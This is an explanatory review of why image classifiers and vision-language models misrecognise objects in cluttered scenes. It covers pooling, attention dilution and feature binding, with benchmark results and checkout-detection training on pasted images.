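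The two readings are easier to tell apart when a change to the scene carries no evidence about what the object is. Random noise around a cat is not evidence that it is a dog, and moving an elephant across the same room does not make it more likely to be a chair. No sensible weighing of evidence would produce the errors that Rosenfeld and colleagues saw in these cases. The camera-trap classifier, by contrast, may have used its evidence sensibly for the ten sites it was trained on. It went wrong by using that evidence in the same way at sites where it no longer held, and nothing in its training had penalised that.

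Bersch and colleagues tested whether information about the object survives inside a transformer, ViT-B/16, by reading off which class each patch of the image favoured in the last layer. In some of the wrong answers, many patches still favoured the correct object. A simple procedure that gave these patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though this was measured on the same pictures used to develop the procedure. In these errors, the information was present but the network combined it badly. However, most of the additional errors on unfamiliar backgrounds, and so most of the fall in accuracy with distance, came from images in which few patches favoured the correct object at all.

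Accuracy scores alone can exaggerate the role of the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examines a test for CLIP models that divides photographs into an easy and a hard set, supposedly by how well the background fits. The models misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard one. Yet when the researchers traced which regions of the picture had influenced the answers, they attributed nearly the same proportion to the background in both sets, about 6%. A photograph with a strange setting may instead be hard because the animal looks like another species.

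## Why does the answer change when the object does not?

A classifier's scores depend on the whole image, so other objects can change the result at several stages even when the target's pixels stay the same. The same wrong label can come from any of these stages, so finding the cause requires looking inside the network or changing one stage at a time.

### Averaging over the whole image

Most current classifiers average the responses at all positions and then calculate the class scores from that average. As Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out, a network that calculated class scores at each position and then averaged those would get the same result, provided that the scores are plain weighted sums. The positions form a coarse grid, so for every class

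score for the image = sum of the scores in all cells ÷ number of cells

In this invented example, a network averages each class's score over a grid of 7 by 7 cells and answers with the class that has the highest mean. A banana fills 6 cells. The class "banana" scores 4 in each of them and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is 24/49, or 0.49. No other class scores above 0, so the network answers "banana". Then somebody adds a mug that fills 12 other cells. The class "mug" scores 3 in each of those and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is 36/49, or 0.73. The network now answers "mug", although the scores for "banana" have not changed. At 3 per cell, any mug that filled more than eight cells would have won. If the network used the maximum instead of the mean, "banana" would win by 4 to 3.

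The tester might accept the mug as an answer because it is a real object, but the same thing can happen with cells that contain no distinct object. Karjauv notes that standard classifiers have no class for background, so they have to assign scores for the ordinary classes even to a cell full of sky. A large area that vaguely resembles something can therefore outweigh a small, clear object.

Karjauv read the class scores in every cell for the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A to see how often the right answer is present before the averaging. The figures are percentages of images.

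| | Image labelled correctly | Right class highest in at least one cell |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.2 | 38.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 17.9 | 51.9 |
| Swin | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| MaxViT | 23.3 | 56.9 |

The second column is a generous measure because it counts any image in which at least one cell favoured the right class, even if that cell was not on the object. ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes to check the cell's location against. Averaging can explain only some of the errors, since in 43% to 69% of the images no cell favoured the right class, and taking the maximum could not have corrected the answer.

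Better evidence would come from keeping the cell scores fixed, changing only the pooling rule, and counting how many answers become right and how many become wrong. Bersch and colleagues came close by giving more weight to the patches that favoured the correct object. Their results suggest that averaging causes only a minority of the errors on unfamiliar backgrounds.

Averaging can also combine weak evidence from many cells into a correct answer, whereas a maximum would ignore that evidence. ResNet-50 labelled 80.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, although only 33.7% of the cells covering the object favoured the right class. The choice between averaging and taking the maximum also affects what a network learns. According to *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017), maximum pooling adjusts the network only for the position with the highest response,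 so the network learns the most distinctive part of an object. Average pooling spreads the adjustment over all positions, so the network also tends to learn background that often accompanies the object.

### Units that receive input from two objects

In the example, adding the mug did not change the scores of the banana's cells. In a real network it might, because each response in a late layer depends on a large patch of the image, called its receptive field, which may include the mug.

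A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces any negative total with 0. Suppose a banana contributes 5 to the total and a mug contributes −3. The unit's response is 5 to the banana alone and 0 to the mug alone, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that mugs have no effect on it. With both in the receptive field, the response is 2. The next layer receives a different input for the same banana, and enough such changes can produce a different label.

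Karjauv's measurements show how widely information spreads. In Swin and MaxViT, which use attention, the correct class scored highest in at least one background cell for about 90% of ImageNet photographs. Covering the object reduced this to 36–38%, so much of the evidence in those background cells had come from the object. In the three convolutional networks, the figure fell less, from 35–55% to 25–35%.

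Information spreading from the background into the object's cells seems to do little harm on ordinary photographs. When Karjauv covered everything except the object, the share of object cells that favoured the right class changed by less than two points in all five networks. But the backgrounds in ImageNet mostly suit their objects, and larger gains and losses could have cancelled out. The result doesn't show how a rival object or an unfamiliar background would affect the same cells.

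A direct test would be to record a layer's responses to the target alone, then run the network on the full scene with those responses substituted at the target's position. If the network then gave the right answer, the scene's changes to those responses had caused the error. Kang and colleagues used the same logic to study occlusion when they exchanged internal states between pictures with different front objects.

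### How neurons respond to two objects

The brain faces a similar problem. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, respond to particular objects and often have receptive fields large enough to contain several of them. In *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* (2005), Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo recorded from such neurons in three monkeys. The monkeys kept their eyes on a central point while shapes appeared for a tenth of a second, either alone or together without touching. Of 104 neurons, 79 responded to at least one object shown alone.

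The researchers plotted each neuron's response to a pair of objects against the sum of its responses to the two objects alone. A slope of 1 would mean that the neuron adds the two responses, and a slope of 0.5 would mean that it averages them. The slope was 0.55 for pairs and 0.37 for groups of three, where averaging predicts 0.33. For example, a neuron that fires 40 times a second for a cross and 10 times for a star should fire about 25 times for both together, rather than the 40 times it would fire if the star had no effect.

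Even a shape that produced no measurable response alone could lower the response to a preferred shape, like the mug in the example above. When the second object was less than half as effective as the first, it reduced the response by 30% on average. Only 8 of the 64 neurons tested this way showed a drop of less than 5%. Zoccolan and colleagues argue that shifts of attention between the objects cannot explain the averaging. They think the brain more likely scales each response down according to the total activity, a process called normalisation.

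Monkeys and people usually recognise an object among others, so a change in each neuron's response need not prevent recognition. If the pattern across all neurons is the average of the patterns that two objects produce when shown alone, both patterns are still present at reduced strength, and a later stage may be able to separate them.

Artificial networks may preserve less of this structure. Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Representing Multiple Visual Objects in the Human Brain and Convolutional Neural Networks*, used brain scans of people looking at bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes, alone or in pairs. In the human counterpart of the monkeys' region, about 75% of the measured points had a slope near 0.5, compared with 5% to 35% of the units in the networks' layers. The pattern for a pair also matched the average of the single patterns less well in the networks than in the brain,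 except in the last layer of ResNet-50. Mocz and colleagues suggest that this makes the individual objects harder to recover, but they did not test whether it leads to wrong labels. Their comparison is also uneven, because each point in a scan covers around a million neurons, and Zoccolan and colleagues had found that averaging becomes almost perfect when the responses of many neurons are combined.

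A slope near 0.5 can be meaningless. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) measured slopes of 0.60 for pairs and 0.42 for triplets in a late layer of VGG-16. An untrained copy of the network gave a slope of exactly 0.5, but only because it responded almost identically to every image.

Averaging also does not hold across the whole visual cortex. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, recorded from an area where most neurons respond to faces. They showed a face together with another object and calculated the face's weight in the response, where 0.5 means averaging and 1 means the other object has no effect. The typical weight was between 0.84 and 0.96 when the face was in the half of the visual field opposite the recorded side of the brain. When the positions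 were reversed, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.78, depending on which of the two had more contrast. Normalisation can explain both results if a neuron's neighbours determine how much its response shrinks. Where the neighbours also prefer faces, an object such as a bowling bag hardly excites them, so it barely reduces the response to the face.

### Attention spread too thinly

In a transformer, attention usually turns each patch's score into a weight with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of that score and divides by the total for all patches. If one relevant patch scores a points more than each of n irrelevant ones, then

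weight of the relevant patch = eᵃ / (eᵃ + n)

With an advantage of 3, eᵃ is about 20, and the weight falls quickly as distractors are added.

| Irrelevant patches | Weight of the relevant patch |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution is unavoidable if the scores have fixed upper and lower limits. Each item's weight shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. The paper also shows this in a model trained on sets of at most 16 items, whose attention gradually evened out on larger sets.

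The proof applies only loosely to cluttered photographs, because clutter doesn't add patches. A transformer that cuts a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel squares always has 196 patches, whether the banana lies on a bare table or in a full kitchen. The kitchen changes the patches' scores. If the other 195 patches each score 5 points less than the relevant one, the relevant patch has a weight of 0.43. If the kitchen objects narrow that gap to 3 points, the weight drops to 0.09. Larger images do add patches, so the proof applies more directly to them. *SEMA* (2025) mentions medical images that produce around a billion patches.

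Attention can learn to compensate by giving the relevant patch a bigger advantage. To keep a weight of 0.67 when the distractors increase from 10 to 1,000, the advantage has to rise from 3 to about 7.6. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of items, which is slow enough to be achievable. But training on uncluttered pictures does little to make a network learn a larger advantage than those pictures require. The same paper analyses a different formula that gives a weight of exactly zero to items that score far enough below the best.

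Another option is to divide all scores by a number called the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on the highest scores. In a task with tables of cards, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) found that the best fixed temperature for 8 cards failed with 48 or more, and the best one for 32 cards failed with 256 or more. Lowering the temperature as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs rose gave the right answer at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

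But concentrating attention exposes a different weakness. In a second task, the networks trained on sets of at most 16 items and had to pick the one with the highest priority. They learned to score some classes of item slightly too high or too low, which made no difference in small sets. Among thousands of items, neighbouring priorities differed by less than these errors, so the networks ranked the items by class rather than by priority.

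A small attention weight on the target does not necessarily change the answer, because later layers may ignore what the other patches contribute. To confirm that diluted attention caused an error, a researcher would have to raise the target's weight and check whether the model then gave the right label. In some cases it probably would not. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues on vision-language models that seem to register the relevant part of an image but do not fully use it in the answer.

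### Features without owners

A network can also keep every feature of a scene but lose the information about which object each feature belongs to. Linking features to their objects is called binding. A simple code loses this information if it has one unit each for red, green, square and circle, and adds up the features of all the objects present.

| Scene | Red | Green | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
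| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square and green circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green square and red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each object has a distinct code when it appears alone, but the two scenes in the last rows share the same code, so no amount of training would let a later layer distinguish them. Taking the maximum of each feature instead of the sum gives the same four ones, so the pooling rule that worked in the banana example does not help here. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls this ambiguity the "superposition catastrophe" and traces a simple form of it to Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, in 1961.

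Hinton's *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems* (1981) describes the same difficulty with a large circle and a small square. One solution is to represent a single object at a time. Another is to have a separate unit for every combination, such as "red square", but the number of units grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 units if each colour and shape has its own unit, and 100 if each combination does. A part of a solid object can vary in position, orientation and size along seven dimensions, and Hinton calculated that 100 distinguishable values on each would give 10¹⁴ possible features of a single type. He therefore proposed units that respond to broad, overlapping ranges of values, so that the combination of active units identifies the feature.

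Convolutional networks handle this better than the simple code because a grid of weights covers colour and shape at the same place and can respond specifically to a red corner. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) describes convolution as a localised form of binding, and adds that most recognition benchmarks avoid the problem by assuming one prominent object. Convolution helps less in later layers, where a receptive field may contain several objects. For instance, a network that recognised zebras by a horse's outline and stripes might label a horse beside a striped awning as a zebra, an error that pictures of isolated horses would never reveal.

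Testing whether a layer has lost binding requires pairs of scenes that contain the same features in different combinations. If no readout trained on the layer's responses can tell the two scenes apart, this suggests that the layer has lost the information about which features go together. If a readout can tell them apart, the layer still has that information, but the network may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) is named for this distinction.

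*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a method that can show whether a model relies on such information. The researchers copy part of the model's internal state from one input into its processing of another, then measure how far the answer shifts towards the one the copied state implies. They test only examples that the model answers correctly, which is sensible for studying how binding works. Explaining binding errors would require the same experiment on scenes the model gets wrong.

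### What training rewards

Some errors may come from what the network was trained to detect, even if it combines the evidence perfectly. When a photograph of a banana and a mug has the single label "banana", training raises the score for "banana" and lowers the score for "mug", even though the mug is there. If the network gives each a probability of one half, training raises one score as strongly as it lowers the other. Such training would probably teach a network to name one object and suppress the rest.

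Karjauv tested this with artificial pictures that each contained three to five shapes from 20 classes. The label named one of the visible shapes at random, so a network that recognised all of them could match it only about 26% of the time. A convolutional network and a lightly trained transformer both reached that level. Karjauv then looked at the scores in each cell and found that 94% of the cells on shapes favoured a class that was present in the convolutional network, and 63% did in the transformer. Single labels therefore do not prevent a network from learning about every object in a crowded picture.

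The labels of real photographs are not random, however. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, an ImageNet label typically reflects the search query that found the image, and often does not name the most prominent object. When several objects are visible, a network therefore has to predict which one somebody was searching for, and the setting may be a useful clue.

Captions probably introduce a similar bias, because people tend to write about the main subject. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) mapped the regions that CLIP relied on and found that it barely responded to a person in pictures dominated by a plane, motorcycle or bus. The paper attributes this partly to training on web captions. That is plausible, but maps from a finished model cannot separate the effect of the captions from the effect of the model's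 design.

If the label regularly occurs with something other than the object, the network can learn a shortcut, a rule that works in training without depending on the object. For example, it can treat water as evidence for sea lions, or count black squares to recognise a full row. Changing what occurs together in training can provide strong evidence for a shortcut. Xiao and colleagues did this with backgrounds, and the network's errors changed accordingly.

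People, like machines, recognize objects less accurately in unsuitable settings. Jacob and colleagues tested the network VGG-16 on pictures that earlier experiments had used with people, such as a hatchet in a forest or in a supermarket. The network's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower in unsuitable settings, while people's was 13 or 14 points lower, about half as much. However, the comparison used only 40 pairs of scenes.

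A simpler test is to cover the object and see whether the surroundings alone produce its label, but the cover itself can mislead. When Karjauv covered the spider in one photograph of a garden spider, some cells on the web changed from "spider web" to "garden spider", which could suggest a learned link between webs and spiders. When Karjauv instead removed the spider with an image generator, the web cells still favoured "spider web". Some of them switched to "garden spider" only after Karjauv added the same cover to the edited picture.

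## Do current vision-language models still fail?

A tester can tell a vision-language model which object to name, which removes one source of error that affects classifiers. Even so, the best models of 2024 made mistakes on tasks with simple coloured shapes that people find easy. Models have improved since then, but it is harder to say how many of these mistakes the newest ones still make, because most detailed experiments use small open models or commercial ones from 2024.

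### Searching and counting among similar objects

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two search tasks from psychology. In the easy one, the models had to say whether a picture of red circles also contained a green circle. All four were always right, whether there were 4 red circles or 50. In the hard one, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added. Half of the pictures contained the target, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

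The number of objects can't explain this, since 50 red circles did not reduce performance. Campbell and colleagues blame a failure of binding. A picture of red Ls and green Ts contains both "green" and "L" even when it has no green L. People make the same kind of mistake when they have to answer quickly, but they can avoid it by checking the objects one at a time.

In another test, the models had to list every object in a crowded picture. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can together lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there, and the lists contained more errors when a picture had more such trios. This fits the explanation that the models swap features between objects, but the score counted every difference between the list and the picture, not only swapped features.

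The models also counted well up to five objects but did much worse with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all were identical. Campbell and colleagues again attribute this to interference between similar objects. The reason may be simpler. The models had to describe the picture before giving a number, and it is easier to list different objects without skipping or repeating one.

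### Shapes that touch or overlap

GPT-4o did very well on ordinary eye charts, where each symbol stands apart from the others. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) therefore built BlindTest from simple shapes that touch, overlap or lie close together. Its seven tasks include counting how many times two lines cross and saying whether two circles overlap. Four leading models averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

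One task resembles crowding. All the models could read a long word such as "Subdermatoglyphic" and recognise a red circle on its own. When the circle was drawn around one letter of the word, they named that letter correctly only 72% to 88% of the time, and often gave an adjacent letter instead. Putting spaces between the letters helped, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95% with three spaces. People who experience crowding also tend to report a neighbour of the target. But a model could make the same error even if it recognised every letter, by misplacing the circle by one letter.

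Some mistakes came from a bias toward a familiar pattern. All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles, accuracy dropped to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted images with more than five circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. The circles were arranged like the Olympic rings, which always number five and are very common in web images. Moving the circles apart raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 66% to 100%, so overlap was the main problem for that model. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not improve consistently and still struggled with more than six shapes.

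### Does the image encoder lose the information?

A vision-language model can fail at several stages. An image encoder first turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a small connecting layer then converts these lists into a form that the language model can use. If the encoder does not record the gap between two circles, the later stages cannot recover it.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues checked this in two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5. They kept each encoder fixed, averaged its output over all patches and trained a simple readout to answer from that average. The readouts were right at least 99.47% of the time on both the circles and the line crossings, and readouts placed after the connecting layer did just as well. The complete models scored only 73% and 84% on the circles, where guessing gives 50%. On the line crossings they scored 33% and 38%, where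 guessing gives 33%.

The information was therefore still present when the language model received the image. However, each readout had learned its one task from thousands of examples, while the complete models were given the task only as a written question. It is fair to conclude that the language model had not learned to use the information. The language model's size also matters. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision use the same type of encoder, but the one with 72 billion weights read the circled letters far better than the one with half a billion.

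Pictures with two shapes are an easy case for an encoder. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested encoders on pictures with 10 to 50 distractors. The readout had to identify the colour and shape of a target, the only object that was both a circle or triangle and red, yellow or purple. Each distractor had one of these shapes or one of these colours, but never both. They also made a copy of each picture in which the target swapped features with another object, which kept the total number of each colour and shape the same. A readout was counted as correct only if it was right on both versions.

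In a second task, all the objects were black and only the target's shape mattered. The third task was to identify the colour of each of two objects of the same kind in a photograph, such as a brown animal above a white one. The table gives the percentage of pairs with both answers right for SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions.

| What the readout received | Coloured shapes | Black shapes | Photographs |
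|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder's own summary of the image | 3.2 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| The average of all patches | 3.5 | 58.9 | 4.3 |
| Patches weighted by learned attention | 93.5 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Only the patches on the target | 99.3 | 97.9 | 33.0 |
| Guessing | 2.8 | 25 | 1 |

When a coloured target appeared alone, every readout was at least 99.6% accurate. That score counts single pictures, so subtracting the table's figures from it would not give a context gap. But the contrast shows that the average, though a good enough summary of one object, is nearly useless for finding an object among many.

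The target's size helps to explain why. It is 14 pixels wide, about as wide as a patch, so it touches at most four of the 729 patches and contributes around half a per cent of the average. That is enough on a white background, where nothing else varies, but in a crowd the other objects change the average far more than the target does. This also explains why averaging did no harm in BlindTest, where the two shapes were the only things in the picture.

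A typical vision-language model passes all the patches to the language model, not just their average. For coloured shapes, at least, the encoder keeps nearly everything the model needs, and the hard part is picking out the right patches. The results for photographs are less clear, because even the readout that received only the target's patches was right on just a third of the pairs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute this low accuracy largely to inaccurate boxes, wrong labels and objects with several colours.

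There is some direct evidence that complete models pick out the wrong patches. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, searched for a target, it attended mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape. The model's internal patterns for single objects were also partly similar for a green L and a green T, and for a green L and a red L, as one would expect if colour and shape have separate codes. A search for a green L would then partly match everything green and everything L-shaped.

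Haputhanthri and colleagues say this confirms the cause of the binding errors. Their account is plausible, but attention on the wrong objects could also result from an error that arose elsewhere. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) report a related mechanism in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. The models they studied distinguish objects by giving each one an index based on its position, regardless of its colour or shape, and binding errors occur when this indexing fails.

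### Counting objects behind a cover

Choosing the right patches is not enough when something covers part of the picture. In *CAPTURe*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) collected 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as cans in rows, and put a black box over some of the objects. Models had to give the total number of objects, assuming the pattern continued behind the box. On average, a photograph contained about 61 objects, 14 of them covered. The models saw every picture with and without the box, so the test was paired.

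The error for each picture is the difference between the answer and the true number, divided by their sum. GPT-4o, for example, counted 23 bottle caps when there were 19, an error of 4/42, or 9.5%. An answer that is off by about a fifth thus counts as an error of roughly 10%. In two further tests, the researchers kept the box but added the objects' positions to the question as text. The table shows the average errors as percentages.

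| | No box | Box | Box, with visible objects listed | Box, with all objects listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.34 | 14.75 | 9.20 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2-VL | 18.96 | 29.33 | 17.70 | 9.62 |
| InternVL2 | 26.17 | 32.90 | 25.13 | 17.48 |
| Molmo | 25.90 | 32.49 | not tested | not tested |

On a sample of 100 covered photographs, three students had an error of 3.79% and GPT-4o had an error of 14.09%. On covered drawings of up to 15 dots or squares, the students' error was 0.92% and GPT-4o's was 8.40%.

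Covering part of a photograph with a box made every model worse, but most of the error was there without the box. All three models did better on covered photographs with the visible objects listed as text than on complete photographs without a list, so finding the visible objects in the image was a bigger obstacle than working out the hidden ones. The rest of the error has different causes in different models. When the task was only to count a complete list, GPT-4o was nearly right, but InternVL2 still had an error of 17%, so it was poor at counting even without an image.

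The models also had trouble working out what lay behind the box. Errors were six to eight points higher when the list left out the hidden objects than when it included them. The models usually recognized the pattern but were less good at using it to work out how many objects were missing. In the covered drawings, GPT-4o correctly chose between rectangle, triangle and circle 79% of the time, and Qwen2-VL did so 86% of the time.

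A fairly low error doesn't show that a model inferred anything about the hidden objects. A program that counted 47 visible objects perfectly and ignored 14 hidden ones would have an error of 14/108, or 13%, slightly better than GPT-4o's average. Pothiraj and colleagues tested CountGD, which can count only visible objects, on the photographs it had not been trained on. Its error was 10.34%, lower than that of any of the vision-language models they tested.

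### Camouflage and hidden figures

In the tests so far, visible objects have clear outlines. In *ChromouVQA*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) removed the outlines by hiding targets in patterns like Ishihara plates, the coloured-dot pictures doctors use to test colour vision. They report that models did much worse than people, especially when the colours were similar or geometric shapes filled and broke up the figure. Training that matched each camouflaged figure with its plain silhouette helped models recover the overall shape, so lack of practice probably accounts for part of the gap.

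Overlapping letters can be just as hard. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, a 2025 test of fused words, none of the models read "hardware", "checksum" or "decoding" even once, while they read easier words, such as "keyboard" and "password", 39% to 56% of the time. They read even the easiest Chinese idioms only 2.5% to 8% of the time. The paper concludes that the models have no mechanism for separating overlapping strokes. These scores can't show where the failure arises, because the wrong words could come from an encoder that merged the strokes or a language model that misread them. Training a readout on the encoder, as in BlindTest, would help distinguish the two.

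*SemVink* (2025), a paper on content hidden in optical illusions, does attribute the failure to the encoder. It argues that encoders for detailed images produce many nearly identical features, which obscure subtle differences. This need not contradict the BlindTest result, because a gap between two circles shows up in a few patches, whereas a digit made of dots appears only across many patches taken together.

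The Hidden Figures Test in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) is a machine version of Gottschaldt's experiment. A model receives a simple shape and a complex pattern and has to say whether the pattern contains the shape at the same size and orientation. It may answer only "TRUE" or "FALSE", which makes scoring easy, but a model can be right without having found the shape. Asking it to mark the shape's position as well would catch lucky guesses.

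### Does longer reasoning help?

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On BlindTest, this made little difference or lowered scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75% without reasoning and 71.59% with it, and QVQ, a reasoning model, scored almost 12 points lower than Qwen2-VL, its non-reasoning counterpart.

*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that adding objects to a picture lowered accuracy but hardly lengthened the reasoning. Objects whose meaning conflicted with the target did the most harm, and objects that fitted it did little or none. Irrelevant text in the question also lowered accuracy, but it made the reasoning longer. When objects are added, the model probably starts reasoning from a misreading of the picture, and nothing in its reasoning prompts a second look.

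Reasoning seems to help more when it directs attention to particular places. Molmo, an open model, was trained to "point" by writing the coordinates of each object before giving a total. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moves from object to object along with the coordinates. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, Molmo wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. The attention therefore helped determine the answer.

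They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to search pictures of 50 coloured letters for a target. One answered immediately, and the other first listed each object's position, shape and colour. Both were almost perfect when there was one target, as in training. With more targets, which should make the task easier, only the listing version stayed accurate. In a counting task, the training pictures had at most ten objects. On pictures with more objects, the version that answered immediately fell to 0% accuracy, while the listing version did well.

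Haputhanthri and colleagues' conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors holds for their artificial scenes, but on photographs both versions had trouble even with the numbers of objects they had trained on. The listing version also learned from a full description of each scene rather than a single answer, which may explain some of its advantage. The researchers acknowledge that writing such descriptions for every kind of visual question would be impractical.

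### Cropping and enlarging

Some models can edit an image while they work on a question. The model selects a region, and a program crops it from the original image, enlarges it, and returns it to the model as a new image. This removes everything outside the region and gives the target more patches, which brings the task closer to isolated recognition.

Cropping can help a lot when the original picture has more detail than the encoder can take in. Suppose a photograph 3,840 pixels wide is reduced to 384 pixels. A road sign 60 pixels wide shrinks to 6, less than half the width of a 14-pixel patch. If the model instead cuts out a region 240 pixels wide and enlarges it to 384, the sign is 96 pixels wide and spans almost seven patches. GPT-4o's detailed mode does something similar, but it processes the image in 512-pixel tiles instead of choosing a region. The edge of a tile may cut through the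 target, and any flankers inside the tile remain.

Cropping helps only if the model chooses the right region. It helped Borji's classifiers, but a person had drawn the boxes. On the photographs in Michalkiewicz and colleagues' experiment, readouts that received the target's location got almost twice as many pairs right as those that learned where to look from the question. This gap roughly indicates how much accuracy is lost when the model has to find the target. Both kinds of readout selected patches after the encoder had processed the whole picture, so the comparison doesn't measure any gain from enlarging the target or removing its surroundings.

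When a model searches for a green L among 49 similar letters, the hard part is choosing the right crop. If it can't find the letter in the full picture, it may have to check up to 50 places. Some tasks need the wider view, since a close-up of an Ishihara plate shows a few coloured dots but no digit. Cropping also can't reveal hidden objects, such as cans behind a black box.

### Which failures have disappeared?

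By 2024, leading models could read a clearly printed word, name a simple shape and spot one green circle among 50 red ones without error. They could also describe odd scenes, such as a man ironing on a moving taxi, so well that researchers had begun using such pictures as a routine check. This is a clear advance on the detector that mistook an elephant in a living room for a chair.

Other failures shrank quickly from one version to the next. Claude 3 Sonnet counted overlapping pentagons correctly 2% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about four months later, did so 78% of the time. Results from *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of tasks meant to expose weaknesses, suggest more recent progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category where both were scored, in one case by 87.5% to 54.7%. The collection also covers text-only models and image generators,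 so these scores show general improvement rather than better recognition in crowded scenes.

Scores for the leading models of 2026 on BlindTest, CAPTURe and the search for a green L are hard to find. The failures on these tests may have disappeared too, but the pentagon results show that a model's score is a poor guide to its successor's, and general progress is not evidence that a particular error has gone.

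## Can training or design close the gap?

A shop that wants a camera to recognise the goods on a checkout counter can easily photograph each product alone, but not every combination, since there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five different products from a stock of 200. *RPC* (Wei, Cui and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of photographs for studying this problem, in which the training pictures show single products and the test pictures show full counters.

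### A checkout that learns from single products

RPC has 53,739 training photographs of 200 packaged products, such as drinks, sweets and instant noodles. Each product sat on a turntable while four cameras photographed it at every 9 degrees of rotation. Another 30,000 photographs show an average of about 12 products on a white board that stands in for the counter. The products lie at random angles and sometimes partly cover one another. Wei and colleagues' *RPC-Dataset Project Page* assigns 24,000 of these scenes to testing and 6,000 to validation, which is normally used to adjust a method before the final test.

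Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on four sets of pictures. They made the "pasted" set by placing cut-out products on a background, and the "rendered" set by running those pictures through a program that makes them look more like photographs. The table gives the main measure, checkout accuracy, which is the percentage of pictures for which a detector lists every product and its quantity correctly.

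| Training pictures | 3–10 products | 10–15 products | 15–20 products | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single products | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Pasted | 18.49 | 6.54 | 2.91 | 9.27 |
| Rendered | 63.19 | 43.02 | 31.01 | 45.60 |
| Pasted and rendered | 73.17 | 54.69 | 42.48 | 56.68 |

Training on single products failed almost completely. On the easiest pictures, which showed about 7.15 products on average, the detector made 7.83 counting errors per picture, more than if it had reported no products at all. Clutter is one possible reason, but the counter pictures also differed from the turntable pictures in background and lighting, and every training picture contained exactly one product.

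Checkout accuracy is also much stricter than accuracy on single objects. If a detector got each product right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would list all 12 correctly in 54% of pictures. The best of the four detectors averaged fewer than one counting error per picture, yet 43% of its lists were wrong. The table therefore shows which training pictures work better, but the difference between two rows does not measure a context gap.

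### Making scenes by pasting

The usual name for the pasting method is "cut-paste-learn", after *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017). It works as follows.

1. A program cuts each object out of its photograph along the outline.
2. It picks several objects and a background at random.
3. It rotates and resizes each object and pastes it in. In the RPC pictures, products could lie at any angle, but no product could be more than half hidden.
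4. The program chose the positions, so it already knows the label and box of every object, and nobody has to draw them.
5. An ordinary detector learns from the finished pictures, with each product as a separate class.

The method does not depend on a particular detector. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) uses it as a strong baseline with five detectors, including a transformer.

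Pasting rules out some of the shortcuts that isolated pictures allow. For example, counting black squares no longer identifies a full row once the training pictures include stray squares and incomplete rows. A detector can't learn to treat everything on the counter as one product if its training pictures contain a dozen products.

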